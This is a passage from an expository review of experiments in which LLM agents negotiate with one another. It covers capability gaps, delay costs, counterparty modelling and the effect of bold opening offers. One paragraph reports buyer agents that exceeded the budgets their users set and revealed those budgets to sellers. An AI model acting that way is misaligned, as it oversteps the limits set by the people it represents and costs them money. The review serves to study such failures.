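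The researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini to measure the effect of a capability gap. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the combined profit.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3 | 41.9 |

As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when the roles were reversed. Negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was selling, which Liang and Xu attribute to its holding out for better terms. Here the stronger model held out longer, although a weak player can sometimes benefit from being unable to give way, as the automaton that never swerved did in the game of chicken.

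Every mixed negotiation ended in agreement, and mixed pairs obtained about as much of the possible profit as matched pairs. The gap therefore changed how the agents divided the profit without making them worse at reaching a deal.

When a strong and a weaker model from the same provider swapped roles, the buyer's share of the profit changed by about 17 percentage points. Liang and Xu made the same swap with the leading models of three different companies. The share changed by 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 11 points for GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max was a poor seller, keeping only 27 percent of the profit on average against the other two. The choice of provider can therefore matter about as much as the choice between a strong and a weaker model from one provider. This comparison is rough because it uses only one pair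 to represent the capability gap, and the three leading models may not be equally capable.

The agents' instructions, which stated how much a round of delay would reduce each side's payoff, mattered even more. In the negotiations between OpenAI's two models, buyers got about 67 percent of the profit when delay hurt the seller much more, and about 26 percent when it hurt the buyer much more. Bargaining theory also predicts that the side hurt less by delay will do better, but it predicts a larger difference than the models produced.

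### What a weak agent can cost

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real cars, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew the buyer's budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. In a separate test with six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally got better prices as buyers and sellers.

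The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model changed it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. The supply-chain results show the same pattern. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 improved a seller's share by 6.7 or 14.4 points, depending on the buyer, and a buyer's share by 2.7 or 10.4 points, depending on the seller.

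Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost to users by comparing mixed pairs with two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of their strongest negotiators. Three weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than a copy of DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from DeepSeek-R1, and received 7 to 14 percent less when selling to it. These figures come from only 39 negotiations per pair, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they largely depend on the most expensive properties.

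Some agents also ignored their instructions. Buyers exceeded their budgets in about 6 percent of cases when running on GPT-3.5 and about 12 percent when running on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Other buyers paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. The seller could get this higher price without any insight into the buyer, just by asking for the budget and then raising the price.

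A weak agent can lose money even when its opponent is equally weak. In Liang and Xu's experiments with identical models on both sides, the weakest models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A short program that calculates each side's expected profit could block such contracts, even if a far more capable model had proposed them, but it could not check whether a profitable contract was the best one available.

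### Knowing what the other side wants

A stronger model might win by working out what its opponent wants and how the opponent will respond, as the deeper sender did in the simulated ultimatum game. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models bargain this way. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the price, colour, delivery date and warranty in a car sale. Each had its own priorities, and in some negotiations one or both also received a ranked list of the other's.

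The table shows how well each side did, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is that side's ideal contract. The scores cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Who had the other's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14 |

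Giving the list only to the seller clearly helped the buyer. The seller's score fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance. In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, often early in the negotiation. But they tended to give the other side what it wanted without asking for anything in return. For example, sellers who gave way on the car's model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

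Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. This didn't make the final contracts more efficient, and when both sides had the lists, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 percent.

These results show that a model can have information about its opponent's priorities without benefiting from it. They don't show how a strong model would use that information against a weak one, because both sides always ran on the same model. The informed agents also didn't have to infer these priorities, because their instructions included them.

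Other experiments suggest that models find it harder to infer what another agent believes or wants than to act on that information. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested GPT-5.4 on a repeated game of hide-and-seek against simple programs whose beliefs the researchers could calculate exactly. When they told the model what its opponent believed, it chose the best available option 96.3 percent of the time, up from 66.7 percent. Asking the model to work out and report those beliefs did not reliably improve its predictions. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 160 negotiations, where models' estimates of a partner's preferences shifted with the models' own interests even though nothing about the partner had changed.

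The difference between the tasks may explain why GPT-5.4 used its information well and the car sellers didn't. A correct belief in hide-and-seek immediately implies the best move, whereas an agent in the car negotiation has to turn the same kind of knowledge into a series of trades.

### The advantage of a bold opening

A model could also win by asking for more at the start. In the car negotiations, the final price closely followed the first price either side proposed and had little to do with how much each side cared about price. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35.

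*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between opening and final prices when copies of the same model negotiated with each other (0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). But the study expressed both prices relative to the same two limits, the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Those limits varied from game to game, so this method would produce some correlation even if the opening price had no influence on the final one.

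Experiments that vary the opening offer give better evidence. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that the average price of a camera changed with the initial price and was lower when the buyer made the first offer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), sellers opened with a high price. When OpenAI's reasoning model o1 replaced GPT-4o as the buyer, it got a lower final price in 35 of 50 selected cases. Better reasoning may therefore help a buyer ignore an inflated opening offer, even without any insight into the seller.

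A small model can also learn to make bolder opening offers. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of a 4-billion-parameter model for each of six kinds of negotiation. The model's average score rose from 0.389 to 0.619, matching the much larger GPT-5.1 but remaining below GPT-5.5's 0.708. The share of its opening offers as a buyer that were below its target price rose from 3 to 78 percent. Training changed other behaviour too, so bolder openings may account for only part of the improvement. Some reasoning about the opponent may still help, since the study also found that models better at predicting the opponent's next action got better results, whereas skill at inferring its preferences made no such difference.

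Liang and Xu also tested whether persuasive language or longer reasoning could explain the differences between providers. The differences persisted when agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with a copy of itself, making both copies reason for longer shortened negotiations but didn't change how they divided the profit. Because both sides had the extra reasoning, any advantage from it could have cancelled out. A fairer test would give it to only one side.

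### How to tell the explanations apart

An experiment could have a strong and a weak model sell the same items to the same buyers, then repeat the sales with software choosing the opening prices at random. Suppose the strong model normally opens at $60 and sells for $50, while the weak one opens at $40 and sells for $35. If random openings reduced the difference between their average sale prices to $3, the openings would account for most of the original $15 difference. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) already randomises how demanding the opponent's first offer is, partly so that the offer doesn't reveal the opponent's limit.

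If a difference remained, the researchers could record the strong model's offers to one group of buyers and repeat them to another group with the same limits, regardless of their replies. If the recorded offers earned as much as the live model, the model's advantage would not depend on responding to the buyer. If the live model earned more, the researchers could ask it to predict each buyer's next offer, as Xie and colleagues did with moves in hide-and-seek, and check whether better predictions led to better prices.

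Random openings would also remove any skill the strong model had in choosing its first price. Asking $60 for a ruby could be a habit, or it could reflect a good estimate of what buyers will pay. To find out which, researchers could change what the model knows about the buyer and see whether its opening price changes. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, tried something similar with four small OpenAI models negotiating the sale of a house. They varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were, but the models mostly opened at the same extreme prices.
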